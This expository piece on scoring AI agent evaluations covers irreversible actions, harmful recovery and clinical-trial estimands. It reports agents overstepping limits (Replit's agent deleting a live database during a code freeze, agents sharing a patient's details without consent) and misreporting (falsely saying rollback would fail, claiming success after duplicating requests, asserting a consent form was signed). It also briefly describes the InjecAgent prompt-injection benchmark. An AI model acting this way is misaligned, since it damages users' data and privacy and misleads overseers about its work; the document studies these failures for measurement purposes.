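An agent with tools can change things directly, whereas a wrong answer in a chat has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that deleted records, sent messages and payments can have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next. An early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later.

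*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by the remedy available. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action does not, but the agent can make up for it acceptably, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, has no acceptable remedy.

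Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The kettle refund meets the first two conditions if the shop keeps good records and its payment tool allows reversals. It fails the third if the stranger has received a message about an unexpected $40. The reversal corrects the shop's accounts but leaves the stranger puzzled. If the message named the kettle's buyer, the shop has also disclosed personal information.

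Restoring the earlier state can do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a second person changed a different paragraph of a file after the agent had edited it, and restoring the saved copy removed both edits. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a comparison with that state would not have shown the loss.

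Agents often have to recover from a half-finished action. For example, an agent may write code that adds an item to a shopping cart, creates an address and places an order. If the code fails at the third step, the first two have already taken effect, and a rewritten version may repeat them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for such cases in recorded runs on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They replayed 200 of these runs and compared each run's databases before the failure, after it and at the end.

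The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of the 143 cases where the partial action could be confirmed and what followed could be judged. This gives an estimate of 24.6% for the whole collection (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, such as an order. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Agents rarely cleaned up afterwards. Across the full sample, including cases without a confirmed partial action, 49 of 51 harmful recoveries still left a violation at the end.

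These rates may not apply to current agents. Only 9 of the 200 cases involved models from 2026, and more than half of the confirmed cases came from a single configuration. Trofimov and Novikov also acknowledge that some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary planning errors that the agent would have made even without the failure.

### A database that came back

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change working systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

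The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

If the agent had fully restored the database itself before submitting, a check of the final state would have passed the run, as with the kettle refund.

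According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which keeps an agent's experiments away from real data. He also announced improvements to the rollback system, which make deletions easier to undo but don't prevent them.

### How a run can break a rule and pass

A grader that checks only the final state misses three kinds of bad conduct. An agent may do something wrong and reverse it, as the kettle agent did. It may break a rule without leaving a trace in the database, such as by changing a booking without asking for confirmation. Or it may attempt something harmful and fail. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent's $5 million transfer failed only for lack of funds, and calls this pattern "accidental safety".

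Even an exact comparison can find only what the database records. If a refund tool only marks an order as refunded, a second refund leaves the same mark. Trofimov and Novikov cite an earlier study, Rubicon, which showed that the τ²-bench scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

One remedy is to keep a ledger of everything that happened. Li (2026) does this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using simulated services for tasks such as billing and email. The services sometimes fail to confirm a request, and the agent must decide whether to send it again. A run achieves task success if the right effects stand at the end and the agent has damaged no unrelated records. It achieves "exactly-once" success only if, in addition, nothing happened more often than it should have, even temporarily. A run that charges a customer twice and then refunds the extra charge can therefore achieve task success but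 not exactly-once success.

When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six frontier models in the test duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. The agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so their reports would not have revealed the problem. When every request could carry a unique key that made the service ignore repeats, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

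In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right final state by violating procedure. They tested three models on τ-bench, with four runs per task, and had GPT-5 judge the full record of each run. A run passed their stricter test only if it succeeded and the agent followed policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

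| Model | Retail, final result only | Retail, all conditions | Airline, final result only | Airline, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks under the usual score but lost under the stricter one. GPT-5's pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 58% to 24%.

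Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This supports the violations the judge flagged but doesn't show how many it missed. "Corrupt" also covers violations of very different severity, since leaving one question unanswered fails a run just as an unauthorized cancellation does. Cao and colleagues list this equal treatment among their limitations.

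Some procedural rules matter very little. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes runs on τ²-bench in which the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the system's instructions forbade. In other runs, the agent added $248 and $259 correctly but without the required calculator.

The rules are more serious in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a benchmark of patient advocacy. A patient advocate helps someone obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker. The benchmark turns 47 real cases into simulations. Each time the agent takes an action, the simulation checks whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence, and whether the case prohibits the action.

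Fourteen frontier models made 1,974 runs. Of the 921 that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter and allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent booked an evaluation at a different clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had signed a consent form for this evaluation. Cancelling the booking would not have taken back the information.

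Retrying would often have repeated the violation. When a model had a permission failure in a case, 68% of the time it had one in at least two of its three runs. The agents weren't taking shortcuts, since successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that broke none.

### Measuring violations and their severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm it does. For N runs, let v_i be the set of rules broken in run i. Compliance is the share of runs in which that set is empty:

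S_comp = (number of runs with no violation) / N

Each run with a violation receives a weight, w_i, for its most serious one. The weight is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score is one minus the average weight over those runs:

S_harm = 1 − average of w_i over runs with a violation

The combined safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity:

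R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

Suppose the refund agent completes 100 conversations and breaks a rule in five of them. Three violations are low severity, one is medium and one is high. Compliance is 0.95. The average weight is (3 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.45, so the harm score is 0.55. The combined score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.98.

The rules for τ-bench's airline tasks forbid unauthorized changes and require the agent to check identities, get amounts right, and resist attempts to get around policy. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model judge the whole run, because the final result doesn't show whether the agent followed policy along the way. An agent could skip the identity check and still change the right customer's booking. The formulas contain no term for repair, so a later reversal doesn't erase a violation, although a judge might consider the violation less severe.

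The overall reliability score also leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look good on average. The combined safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The top agent on the leaderboard in Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* has a compliance of 0.98 and a harm score of 0.50, which combine to 0.99. One high-severity violation in 100 runs would give the same score, as would four low-severity ones. A reader needs both components, and preferably a description of the worst violation.

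### Mistakes that people also make and fix

Skilled people often make mistakes and catch them. A cashier who types $400 instead of $40 and corrects it before the payment goes through has done the job properly. Nobody expects a flawless record from staff, so it would be unreasonable to demand one from an agent. An agent that notices its errors may also be safer than one that makes slightly fewer but never checks its work.

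This is a good objection to failing a run for any deviation. The benchmarks also can't show that the agents did worse than people would have. BABA-Bench has no human baseline, and a real advocate under pressure might also book an appointment before getting every permission.

But the comparison is only a reason to excuse errors that the agent catches before they affect anybody. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition is a reasonable test of whether an error qualifies. The cashier's error does, because the customer never paid the wrong amount, but sending a patient's details to the wrong clinic does not. Good staff also tell someone when they failed to catch a mistake in time, whereas Li's agents usually reported success after duplicating a request, and Trofimov and Novikov's agents seldom repaired the harm they had done.

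Even incomplete clean-up deserves credit. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), where people compared agents' responses to harm, one rater preferred an agent that promptly deleted a false tweet and then posted a correction admitting the error. An evaluator can credit that response and still record that the agent published the tweet. If the refund agent chooses the wrong account but notices before calling the payment tool, the evaluator need not count the mistake against it. If it notices only after the call, the record should show both the wrong payment and its reversal.

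## What clinical trials learned about intention-to-treat and per-protocol scores

The record of a run can show both a wrong payment and its reversal, but an evaluator still has to turn the run into one result. Clinical trial researchers have faced a similar problem since at least the 1940s. Patients stop taking their pills, switch to another drug, or take something extra when the first drug doesn't help, and researchers must still report whether the drug worked.

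### Who counts after random assignment

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative, often a dummy pill called a placebo. The two groups are then alike on average in age, severity of illness and every other trait, measured or not. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in their randomly assigned groups, regardless of the treatment they actually took. A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the plan. According to the primer *Why intention-to-treat matters*, an intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of prescribing a treatment, while a per-protocol analysis tries to estimate its effect among patients who adhere to it.

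The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by the public health researcher Curt Furberg, finds both approaches in Joseph Bell's 1941 report on a whooping cough vaccine. Bell could not make families accept the vaccine or stop others from getting it elsewhere, so he compared the groups as he had originally selected them, regardless of who had received the vaccine. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated children would have undone the random selection, because families who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it.

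### Patients who lived longer on a placebo

The best-known warning against dropping patients comes from the Coronary Drug Project. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters blood fat levels. Within five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate and 20.9% of those on placebo had died, so the drug seemed to make little difference.

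But about a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80% of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. In 1980 the investigators compared these men with the ones who had taken more. The James Lind Library commentary gives the share who died within five years:

| Group | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took less |
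|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

(The commentary's overall death rates, 18.2% and 19.4%, are a little lower than Murray and Hernán's. They equal the weighted averages of the rates in the table, so they probably cover only the men whose pill-taking was on record.)

Men who took their pills properly had a lower death rate than the others in both rows, by almost ten deaths per 100 men on clofibrate and 13 on placebo. The clofibrate gap alone could be mistaken for an effect of the drug, but a dummy pill is very unlikely to prevent 13 deaths per 100 men. The men who took their pills must have differed from the others in some way. They may have looked after themselves better, or the others may have become too ill to keep up. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial had only a small effect on the placebo gap.

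Selecting reliable patients beforehand didn't prevent the problem either. Before the trial began, every man spent two months on placebo, and only those who took at least 80% of it could join. A later aspirin trial found the same pattern. Among patients who took their pills reliably, 6.1% died on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo. Among those who didn't, the figures were 21.9% and 22.0%.

An evaluator who drops some of an agent's runs can make the same mistake. Suppose two agents face the same 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and each can solve 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones. One agent attempts everything and scores 60%. The other refuses 30 of the hard tasks, all of which it would have failed. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the second agent scores 60 out of 70, or 86%, although both solved the same number of tasks. Difficulty affected both whether the agent refused and whether it would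 have succeeded, much as the men's health may have affected both their pill-taking and their survival.

### The case for per-protocol effects

Some researchers, including Hernán and Robins in *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (2017), consider intention-to-treat insufficient. Hernán, an epidemiologist, summarizes their position on his reading list, saying that trials also need per-protocol effects but that naive per-protocol analyses are dangerous.

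The argument depends on distinguishing the per-protocol effect from the methods used to estimate it. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* defines it as the effect a trial would have found if every participant had adhered throughout. Dropping the people who didn't adhere is a poor way to estimate this effect, because people who take a heart drug faithfully may also take their blood-pressure pills, which could explain their better health. A proper estimate has to adjust for whatever made people adhere.

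Murray and Hernán tested such an adjustment on the men who received placebo. Taking more placebo shouldn't prevent deaths, so a sound method should find almost no difference in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't. Every four months, the trial had recorded each man's health and how many of his pills he had taken. Murray and Hernán used these records to estimate how likely each man was to keep taking his pills, given his health. They then gave more weight to men who behaved unusually for their condition. For example, a sick man who kept taking his pills also represented similar men who had stopped.

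In a 2016 analysis, this kind of adjustment reduced the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5 (95% interval −2.1 to 7.0). The main estimate in the 2018 analysis was 0.01 points, but its interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2, so by itself it could not rule out a gap as large as the original. The 2016 result is therefore stronger evidence that the method worked. The method required dozens of measurements per man, many repeated at every visit, and few trials have records that detailed.

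Defenders of intention-to-treat usually say that it correctly finds no effect when a treatment has none, that it errs on the side of caution, and that it measures what happens in the real world. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Hernán replied that even the first of these isn't guaranteed, partly because participants in most trials of everyday care know which treatment they are getting and may change other habits as a result. He also pointed out that the same treatment can have different intention-to-treat effects in two trials if patients in one adhere to it better.

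### How intention-to-treat can hide an effect

When some people don't take their assigned treatment, intention-to-treat analysis dilutes its estimated effect. If a drug prevents ten deaths per 100 people who take it, but only half of those assigned to it do so, the intention-to-treat estimate will be about five per 100. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* reanalysed patient records from several trials and found that the estimated effect among people who comply with their assignment was consistently larger than the intention-to-treat effect.

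The same thing happens in trials of AI tools. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial in which 238 physicians either worked as usual or had access to one of two programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One program, Nabla, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, but physicians used the programs in only about a third of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved very roughly 30% when physicians used it. A hospital deciding whether to buy licences needs the 9.5% figure, since its own physicians may use the program just as rarely. A physician who intends to use it at every visit would care more about the 30%.

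Dilution does little harm when a company is trying to show that its drug works, because it makes that harder to show. In a study of side effects, it makes a drug look safer than it is, because people who don't take the drug can't have its side effects. Similarly, if a harness crashed on half of all refund requests before the agent could pay anyone, the share of requests that end in a wrong payment would be about half what it would be with a stable harness.

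Dilution can also mislead in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. If many patients in both groups end up with the same care, the treatments will look alike, so guidelines have recommended adding a per-protocol analysis as a safeguard. *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials* (Morgan, White and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this safeguard failed.

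The TOPPS trial compared two ways of giving platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, to patients with blood cancers. Under the standard policy, patients received platelets whenever their platelet count fell too low. Under the new policy, they received them only when they bled. The investigators would accept the new policy if it caused bleeding in at most 15 more patients per 100. The intention-to-treat estimate was 8.4 more, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 15.2, which just crosses the margin. The per-protocol estimate was 4.5 more, with an interval from −3.0 to 12.0, so the new policy passed by that analysis. The estimates probably differed because the per-protocol analysis excluded a much higher proportion of the patients who bled under the new policy than of those who bled under the standard one.

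Repair can likewise make two agents look alike. Suppose a company wants to switch to a cheaper model and will accept a score up to five points lower. The old model solves 80% of tasks at the first attempt and the new one 60%, but reviewers fix 90% of each model's failures. After repair, the scores are 98% and 96%, so the new model passes even though its first-attempt score is 20 points lower.

Whether the company should switch depends on whether the reviewers will still be there afterwards. If they will, 96% is a fair forecast, but they will have twice as many failures to deal with. If they took part only in the test, the similarity is artificial. Morgan and colleagues use "trial-specific" for events that occur in a trial but would not occur in ordinary practice, and recommend estimating what would have happened without them. When researchers can't tell which events are trial-specific, they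 can analyse the trial both ways and check that the new treatment passes each time. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know how much review a customer will provide could require the cheaper model to pass on both first attempts and repaired outcomes.

### Five attributes and five strategies

People arguing over intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis often confuse what a trial should measure with how to calculate it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, addressed this in its E9(R1) guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). Under the guideline, researchers first define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to know, and then choose an analysis that estimates it. The guideline took effect in Europe on 30 July 2020 (European Medicines Agency, *ICH E9 (R1)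 addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials*, 2020).

An estimand has five attributes, each with a counterpart in an agent evaluation:

- Population: the patients the result is about. For an agent, this is the kind of task, such as refund requests to one shop.
- Treatment: the drug, its dose and any permitted extras. For an agent, this covers the model, the harness, the number of retries and any human help.
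- Variable: what researchers measure for each patient. For an agent, this is usually a pass or fail from the grader.
- Intercurrent events: the rule for handling events that happen after treatment begins and affect the outcome or its meaning.
- Population-level summary: the figure that combines the individual results, such as a difference in death rates or an average pass rate.

ICH's training material lists rescue medication, stopping treatment and death as examples of intercurrent events. It excludes missing data, such as the results of a patient who leaves the study, because missing data are a limitation of the records rather than part of the trial's question. By the same reasoning, a refusal during an agent's run is an intercurrent event, and a log the evaluator accidentally deleted is missing data.

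The guideline sets out five strategies for intercurrent events. The table applies them to rescue medication, which patients take when the treatment being tested isn't controlling their symptoms, and to the repair of an agent's work.

| Strategy | A patient in a pain trial takes a rescue painkiller | An agent's submission fails and a reviewer corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the pain score at the end of the trial anyway | Use the final, corrected result |
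| Hypothetical | Estimate what the pain score would have been without the painkiller | Use the result the task would have had without the correction |
| Composite | Count the patient as a treatment failure | Count the task as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use the pain scores from before the painkiller | Score the work as it stood before the correction |
| Principal stratum | Compare treatments only among patients who would not need the painkiller on either | Compare agents only on tasks that neither would need help with |

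With pass-or-fail grading, the hypothetical, composite and while-on-treatment strategies all count a corrected task as a failure, because repair starts from a failed submission. Only the treatment policy strategy counts it as a success. The principal stratum strategy is of little use for repair because it compares two agents only on tasks that neither needs help with, and both pass all of those by definition. It could still show which agent is cheaper or faster on those tasks.

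Intention-to-treat only requires the evaluator to count every task as assigned, and leaves open whether a corrected task is a success. The evaluator can count any repair as a failure, which is the composite strategy, or score the final result, which is treatment policy. In medicine, as Morgan and colleagues note, an intention-to-treat analysis usually goes with treatment policy. Its closest counterpart in an agent evaluation is therefore the repaired outcome over all tasks, rather than the first-attempt score.

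The strategies differ more when a run crashes. Under the composite strategy, the crash counts as a failure. Under the hypothetical strategy, the evaluator estimates how the run would have ended without the crash. Under the while-on-treatment strategy, the evaluator scores the state the agent had reached. The score under the treatment-policy strategy depends on what happens after a crash in real use. If the operator's system automatically restarts the run, the result of the second run counts.

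Statisticians still disagree about the guideline. Fleming (2025) regrets that it has led many trials to propose hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategies for their main results, because these strategies depend on what happened to patients after randomisation. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics that still need clarification six years after ICH adopted the guideline.

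### Five scores from the same 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 tasks and keeps this ledger:

| What happened | Tasks | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The first submission passed | 58 | 58 |
| The first submission failed, and a correction fixed it | 14 | 14 |
| The first submission failed, and no correction fixed it | 12 | 0 |
| The run crashed, and the evaluator ran it again | 6 | 4 |
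| The agent refused, and a fallback model took over | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

If the four successful reruns needed no correction, the evaluator can calculate at least five success rates:

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58 / 100 | How often does the agent deliver a right result at the first attempt, with no help of any kind? |
| 62% | (58 + 4) / 100 | How often would it do so if runs didn't crash? |
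| 69% | 58 / 84 | When the agent submits something, how often is its first submission right? |
| 83% | (58 + 14 + 4 + 7) / 100 | How often does the whole service deliver a right result, with corrections, reruns and the fallback model? |
| 86% | (58 + 14) / 84 | When the agent submits something, how often is the result right after any corrections? |

The 58% score comes from applying the composite strategy to every event, so corrections, crashes and refusals all count as failures. The 62% score differs only in using the hypothetical strategy for crashes, which replaces each crashed run with one rerun to estimate what would have happened without the crash. This is fair unless the agent caused the crashes, for instance by filling the computer's memory, in which case they should count as failures and 62% is too high.

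The 83% score uses treatment policy throughout. It is a fair forecast for a customer who will have the same reviewers, reruns and fallback model. A customer without the fallback model should expect 76%, because that model solved seven of the tasks. Reviewers also had to handle 26 failed submissions to reach 83%, and their corrections succeeded on only 14.

These three scores count every assigned task, so they are all intention-to-treat scores, although they differ by up to 25 points. The 69% and the 86% are per-protocol scores because they leave out the 16 tasks on which the agent crashed or refused. Both are correct for the 84 submissions. But reading 69% as the agent's success rate on all 100 tasks means assuming that it would have passed 11 of the missing 16, which the ledger alone can't confirm. If the agent had submitted something on all 16, its first-attempt score could have been from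 58% to 74%.

A developer could publish any of the five scores as the agent's "success rate", and readers couldn't calculate the other four from that percentage. For clinical trials, ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* notes that the guideline has researchers report the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group. An evaluator could similarly publish the five rows of the ledger so that readers can calculate the score that fits their use.

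### Estimands in agent research

Two papers from September 2026 apply estimands to agent evaluation. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers measure the benefit of giving agents tools and "skills", which are reusable instructions or programs that an agent can load when needed. It draws on 100 papers and examines 35 in detail. It applies ICH's five attributes to agents, and its list of intercurrent events includes loading a skill and then ignoring it, infrastructure failures, and running out of steps or tokens.

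Zhang uses a coin flip to show how a bias like the one in the Coronary Drug Project can arise even when researchers compare runs on the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time with or without a library of skills, and happens to open the library in exactly the runs that succeed. A researcher pairs each run that had the library with an independent run of the same task that did not, then keeps only the pairs in which the agent opened the library. In these pairs, all the runs with the library succeeded but only half of the others did, so a useless library seems to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. In practice the bias could also make a library look worse than it is, because an agent may look for help after an early mistake. Repair is an extreme case, because reviewers correct only failed work, so comparing the runs they corrected with the rest would make their corrections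 look harmful.

Security tests can also count all runs or only some of them. Zhang's example is InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. InjecAgent reports the attacks' success rate both over all outputs and over valid outputs only. If an attack worked in 10 of 100 runs and 50 of the others produced unusable output, the two rates would be 10% and 20%.

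Zhang's checklist asks researchers to report ten things:

- the question, and what each version of the agent can see
- the population of tasks
- the unit of comparison, how runs are paired, how many there are and how much they vary
- the assumptions behind any causal claim
- how often the agent used the optional component, with separate results for runs where it did and didn't
- counts of gains and losses, with proper intervals for each task if the paper claims that some tasks got worse
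- tokens, calls and time
- whether the runs were live, branched from a saved state or replayed from logs
- measures of the component itself, including its coverage and its exposure to risk
- the size, history and construction cost of the skill library

The requirement for intervals matters because chance differences can easily look like damage when each task is run only a few times. If two versions of an agent each succeed half the time and make three attempts per task, the new version will appear worse on 34% of tasks by luck alone.

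The checklist has no separate item for crashes, refusals or human corrections, although Zhang counts infrastructure failures among the intercurrent events. Anyone using the checklist for an evaluation with repair would have to add such an item.

In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) asks when a higher rank justifies calling one agent better than another. In the main test on SWE-bench Verified, Huang weighted the 12 software projects equally because the benchmark takes far more problems from some than from others. A lead counted only if it was at least two points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten top-ranked systems, five had a clear winner, one depended on how the projects were weighted, and 39 remained unresolved. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had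 a clear winner.

Retry rules can easily change scores by more than the differences between systems. Huang compared four systems on τ²-bench and could not establish a clear winner in any of the six pairings, yet the systems' pass@4 scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher than their pass@1 scores.

Huang's procedure works as a reporting checklist, though it isn't presented as one. Before comparing two agents, an evaluator states the full configuration of each, the population of tasks, who or what decides success, the smallest difference that matters, and how to calculate the uncertainty. To make a claim about a whole ranking, the evaluator must also list the comparisons it covers and set a rule for limiting false alarms. The evaluator then checks that both agents have results for every kind of task in question. Huang recommends reporting cost, delay and repeated attempts separately instead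 of folding them into one ranking, and the number of corrections could be reported separately too. Neither paper sets a rule for scoring repaired work, so evaluators still have to choose one of ICH's strategies themselves.

### Agent runs can be repeated

Doctors can't ethically withhold a rescue painkiller from a patient in severe pain to learn how the patient would have fared without it. Once the patient takes it, researchers can only estimate that outcome. In an agent evaluation, the grader can score the first submission before anyone corrects it, so one run can provide both the first-attempt score and the repaired outcome.

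Evaluators can also rerun a task from the same starting state, whereas each patient goes through a trial only once. Murray and Hernán needed a statistical model and years of health records to estimate what would have happened if men had behaved differently. An evaluator who wants to know how a crashed run would have ended can fix the harness and run the task ten more times. Repeated runs also make the principal stratum strategy more practical, since they show which tasks an agent seldom or never refuses. An agent may still refuse a task in some runs and not others, so the evaluator would estimate a refusal rate for each task rather than sort tasks into two fixed classes.

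To measure what a correction adds, an evaluator can save the state of a run just after the failed submission and continue from it in several copies. Half of the copies receive the correction, and the others receive only a request to try again. Zhang says such comparisons need a complete saved state, an environment that resets properly, and fixed rules for the rest of the run. The copies also have to actually run. One study that Zhang cites tested a shortcut, which changes a step in an old log and assumes that everything afterwards stays the same. After researchers switched to another model partway through a run, only 3% of the replayed states were still valid.

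Many agent scores also differ from trial results in having no control group. Intention-to-treat protects a comparison between groups that random assignment has made similar, and a single success rate involves no such comparison. In that case, all 100 tasks should count simply because users will bring the awkward ones too. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the shared list makes the comparison fair, as random assignment does in a trial, and dropping different tasks for each agent makes it unfair.

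The clinical methods apply almost unchanged when a shop tests two agents on live customers. The shop randomly assigns each customer to an agent, each customer makes a request once, and some give up and call the staff instead. The shop can't replay those conversations. If it excludes the customers who gave up, an agent that drives away everyone with a difficult request could appear better.

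## Crashed, refused and rerun attempts

An evaluator can rerun a failed task within minutes, but a shop can't redo a conversation after the customer has given up. If the rerun succeeds, the evaluator has to decide which result to keep.

A run can end without an answer to grade because the computer hosting it fails, the agent runs out of time or memory, the model refuses, or the agent submits an empty or unreadable reply. The evaluator can count the run as a failure, rerun it, or drop it. Rerunning it is fair when the fault had nothing to do with the agent, since the score would otherwise depend on the quality of the servers. But someone has to decide what caused the fault, often after learning that the run failed.

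### Looking for faults only in failed runs

Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks, and one log in five contains some harmless oddity, such as a slow reply from a server. When a run fails, the evaluator reads the log, and if there is an oddity, reruns the task. Nobody reads the logs of successful runs. If p is the agent's success rate and q the share of logs with an oddity, the expected score is

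p + (1 − p) × q × p

Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks, and 20% of its logs, whether the task succeeded or failed, contain an oddity that did no harm. If the evaluator reruns only the failures with an oddity, once each, the expected score is 55%, five points too high. If the evaluator reruns every task with an oddity, including the successes, the expected score stays at 50%. An evaluator can therefore avoid the bias by writing down before the test which faults justify a rerun, and applying the rule regardless of the result.

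When a server crashes at random, it ends good and bad runs alike, so replacing all the runs it ended introduces no bias. But many crashes are not random.

### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

The most detailed measurements of such crashes come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and noticed that its own scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

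Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench recommends how much of each to give every task. Anthropic's system used that amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it killed a container as soon as memory use exceeded the recommendation, even briefly. The leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed it temporarily.

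Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The table shows three of the settings.

| Limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance (p = 0.40) |
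| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount cut the error rate by 3.7 percentage points but hardly changed the success rate. Most of the runs that had crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. The extra memory made the test more stable without making it easier, and Anthropic regards the effect in this range as a reduction in noise.

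Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to methods that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. A test without resource limits therefore measures something different from a limited one, because it rewards agents that can use the extra resources.

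Whether a run crashes can depend on the agent's approach. In one task, the agent must fit a statistical network to data. Some models start by installing the standard Python data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit. The log records the crash as an infrastructure error, but the agent's choice of method caused it.

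These results are a strong reason not to drop crashed runs. Suppose 60% of all runs succeed and 5.8% crash. Dropping the crashes raises the score to 63.7%, which is accurate only if the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. In Anthropic's experiment, most crashed runs would not have succeeded.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below three points until evaluators document and match their set-ups.

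### Which runs an evaluator may repeat

Some researchers publish their rules for reruns. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang et al., 2026), a paper on training agents faster, allows a rerun only when an infrastructure fault has invalidated an attempt. The rerun must use the same task, model version and random seed, and every rerun is recorded. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets remain failures. If a task stays unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, so nobody can improve the score by removing the task from the denominator.

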